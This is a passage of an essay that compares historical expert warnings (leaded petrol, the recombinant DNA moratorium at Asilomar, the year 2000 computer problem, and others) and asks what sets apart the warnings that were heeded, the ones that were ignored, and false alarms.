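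In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within days of one another after making the lead compound added to petrol. At least six more had died at two other plants. New York banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted there that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

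Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health replied that the public had used leaded petrol for 27 months and that poisonings should have appeared by then. He was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive. A week earlier he had privately agreed with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but he feared that human progress "cannot go on under such restrictions".

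The faster a product's harm would appear, the more reassuring 27 months without visible poisonings should be. As an invented example, say leaded petrol had a 20% chance of being dangerous when it went on sale. If a dangerous product would cause visible poisonings within 27 months nine times out of ten, seeing none in that time cuts the chance to about 2%. If it would cause them that soon only one time in ten, the chance is still about 18%. Henderson was describing a slow poison, so the lack of early poisonings was almost no evidence against the warning.

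The companies' interest in profit explains the warning's failure better than the critics' standing or any vagueness in what they said. The dean of Harvard Medical School and Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, were also worried, and Henderson had said what the harm would be and how it would spread. General Motors, Standard Oil and the chemical company DuPont had created Ethyl together, and alcohol, which also prevented knocking, promised them much less profit. Midgley had publicly praised alcohol blends in 1921, but by 1925 he and his superior were saying that there was no known alternative to lead.

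The conference lasted less than seven hours. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists studied 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers over seven months. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still cause poisoning. It urged the Public Health Service to continue the research, but the service never did. For the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl's petrol as unsafe.

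Independent scientists showed in the 1960s and 1970s that people's bodies contained hundreds of times as much lead as before the industrial revolution. Around the same time, American carmakers began to need unleaded petrol because lead ruined catalytic converters, which clean exhaust. The US Environmental Protection Agency required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from 1974 and gradually reduced the lead in leaded petrol. It estimated that its last big reduction would cost about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits worth several times as much. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* dates the end of American sales to 1986, although leaded petrol was not completely banned for road vehicles until 1996. Europe had banned it by 2000.

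Reducing lead in petrol clearly worked. Children's blood lead fell quickly as lead in the air fell, in both the United States and Europe, although the two regions acted at different times. It is less clear why governments finally acted, because better evidence of harm and carmakers' new interest in unleaded petrol came at the same time.

### Recombinant DNA, where the warners could act

Biologists acted much faster on their own warning about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, soon after the first experiments, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain kinds of experiment, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work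 could resume.

They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory with basic precautions, while riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They ruled out a few experiments. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded, and it began relaxing them within about three years. The main burdens were delayed experiments and the need for specially equipped laboratories.

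This research has caused no known epidemic or illness among the public. In 1979 government scientists reported a direct test of the danger, in which they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice almost never became infected, although the virus itself infected them easily. This is good evidence that the original fear was exaggerated for experiments of that kind, but it doesn't cover every organism that researchers might have made without the rules.

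Several of the usual obstacles to acting on a warning were missing at Asilomar. The scientists who gave the warning were leaders in the field, and they and their colleagues could stop the experiments themselves. The harm they described was speculative, but they specified which experiments to postpone. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so Asilomar is an example of scientists preventing possible accidents, not misuse.

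### The year 2000 problem

According to *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001), nearly all programmers knew that two-digit years would cause trouble in 2000, but most organisations put off repairs until the late 1990s. In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study and urged President Clinton to appoint someone to lead the government's work. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem began work in April 1998, held 35 hearings and sent hundreds of letters to companies and public bodies. The committee says the letters helped move responsibility from technical staff to top managers, a shift it calls crucial. It was praising its own work, but the claim fits the first explanation, since people without the power to spend money had known about the problem for years.

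Governments abroad started later. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and the White House coordinator, John Koskinen, thought perhaps half of them weren't sure why they were there. By June 1999 more than 170 countries were attending, and nearly all had begun a serious national effort.

The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and government spent about $100 billion on fixing the year 2000 problem. But Umpleby reports that repairs usually cost a single organisation less than 1% of operating revenue, so managers could spend the money immediately and adjust their budgets later. A company that did nothing risked losing customers or going bankrupt. The deadline was also fixed, so nobody could treat a lack of failures in 1998 as evidence that the programs were safe.

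Some systems did fail. The Senate committee lists delayed payments from Medicare, the US health programme for older people, double-billing by credit card companies and a degraded spy satellite system. Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000) adds minor problems at two Spanish nuclear reactors. These failures show that the fault was real, but not how many more systems would have failed without repairs. Official counts are unreliable. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international coordinating centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

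Italy had no national coordinator until late 1998 and held its first government-wide meeting in August or September 1999, yet nothing serious went wrong. When the coordinator began asking the main utilities about their systems, they said "It's been fixed." Umpleby's explanation is that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and key businesses without anyone telling the government. Italy's experience therefore isn't good evidence that better-prepared countries wasted their money, because its computers had been worked on too.

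Other late starters are poor comparisons for similar reasons. They could use the lists of faulty equipment that early starters had published, and many turned their computers' clocks back. Engineers in Russia and Ukraine ran some power stations by hand. Koskinen told the Office of International Information Programs (2000) that developing countries had few failures because they depended less on computers and had learned from other countries' repairs.

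Comparing machines is more informative than comparing countries, because an engineer can set an unrepaired machine's clock forward and see whether it fails. The warning about embedded chips, the small computers inside industrial and other equipment, was greatly exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of these chips to fail, but analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. In a factory with 10,000 chips, this reduces the expected number of failures from 200–300 to about 0.1.

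That result doesn't apply to billing, payroll and other software that calculated with dates, where programmers could see the fault in the code. In a lecture, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) argued that the danger was real and that repair work had limited it. This seems right for much of that software, but the size of the danger remains uncertain.

The spending also looks less reasonable in hindsight than it was at the time. Even the people doing the repairs were unsure of the result. Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute said afterwards, "We did not know that it would work," although the institute had been fairly confident the electricity grid would keep running. By the time tests showed how few chips would fail, organisations had only weeks left and had already spent much of the money.

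### Do the same traits mark false alarms?

Clarke and Eddy chose historical cases in which an expert had predicted a disaster and been ignored. A case counts as a "predictable surprise" only if it ended in a crisis or was heading for one. The European Environment Agency's case studies are also mostly of neglected warnings. Even if nearly all these warners met powerful opponents, we don't know whether people whose warnings were mistaken met them just as often.

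Clarke and Eddy accept that most predictions of doom deserve to be ignored. To find the exceptions, they propose a "Cassandra Coefficient", named after the Trojan princess whose accurate prophecies nobody believed. Clarke told Big Think that it scores the warner, the decision-maker, the issue and the critics, each on several criteria. They derived it from warnings that had come true and applied it to people giving warnings today.

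Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) applied the criteria to other warnings. For Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, one of the book's own cases, the reviewer scored the warner high, the decision-makers moderate, and the issue and critics low, and so would have given the warnings fairly low priority. Several other warnings got only a firm "maybe". The reviewer also doubted that the accurate prediction in the book of the bank Citigroup's near-collapse was special, since thousands of similarly competent people warn that something is wrong with a company. This is one reader's scoring, and Clarke and Eddy might score Madoff differently, but a test whose results depend so much on who does the scoring is not much help to an official.

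Mazur drew a fairer sample from Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of more than 40 case studies of technical controversies, which was intended to represent the concerns then in the news. Mazur took the 31 cases about health and used later scientific opinion to judge whether each warning was true. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

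Valid warnings were more likely to come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a campaign group. For example, scientists warned about the X-ray machines that shoe shops used to check fit, while early opponents of fluoride in drinking water were political activists who called it "rat poison". Warnings were also more likely to be valid if they did not appear amid news of other health threats. Heavy publicity made no difference, so it is a poor reason to call someone an alarmist.

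Mazur's method somewhat favours warnings from established scientists, because he generally accepted the verdicts of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences. Where the evidence was still uncertain, as for low doses of X-rays, he counted a warning as valid if regulators had accepted it. The pattern also has important exceptions, such as Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring*, which warned about the pesticide DDT. Carson was writing outside any research institution, and her book followed other widely reported health scares.

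Still, Mazur's results suggest that two of the six explanations describe partly sensible behaviour. An official who gives less weight to warnings from people outside research, or to warnings that arrive during a wave of scares, will ignore some true ones but probably a larger share of false ones. Sending warnings to the wrong department, by contrast, loses true and false ones alike. Companies have a reason to resist expensive precautions whether or not the danger is real, so their resistance isn't evidence either way. A vague warning may be true, but not acting on it can be reasonable because nobody knows what to do about it.

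The three warnings told here in detail allow a rough comparison between one that people ignored and two that they heeded.

| Possible obstacle | Leaded petrol, 1925 | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Year 2000 problem, 1998–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning had not reached people with power | No | No | No, once top managers were involved |
| People took a quiet start as proof of safety | Yes | No | No |
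| Others would suffer most of the harm | Yes | Partly | Mostly not |
| The warners lacked standing | No | No | No |
| The claim was too vague to act on | No | No, although the harm was speculative | No |

The ignored warning differs from the other two only in the quiet start and the division of costs. This fits Le Menestrel and Rode's emphasis on profit, but three famous cases can't establish a rule.

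In March 2011, a tsunami struck several nuclear plants in Japan. It flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down. The Onagawa plant was nearer the earthquake's centre but survived because Tohoku Electric had built it on higher ground, as Yanosuke Hirai, a senior engineer at the company, had urged. Bayesian Investor found little in Clarke and Eddy's account to explain why Hirai succeeded where other warners failed, except that he may have been more confident or louder. His position inside the company may have mattered more.

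An organisation can also act on a warning that turns out to be wrong. Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of asbestos claims, and that disaster apparently made it readier to believe a later warning. In 1986, soon after learning that its fibreglass might be linked to cancer, it labelled the product as possibly carcinogenic, despite its lawyers' reluctance. Nearly five years later, it concluded that the extra cancers among fibreglass workers were not significant enough to justify the label. Le Menestrel and Rode report that the company still benefited commercially from its openness.

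Clarke's *Cultivating Cassandras* proposes protecting qualified experts who dissent and drawing a small warning staff from every cabinet agency. Such a staff might have helped with the year 2000 problem, because programmers knew about the fault long before their managers took it seriously. It would probably have done less about leaded petrol, because the Surgeon General had already heard the warning in 1922 and Ethyl's owners had a great deal of money to lose.
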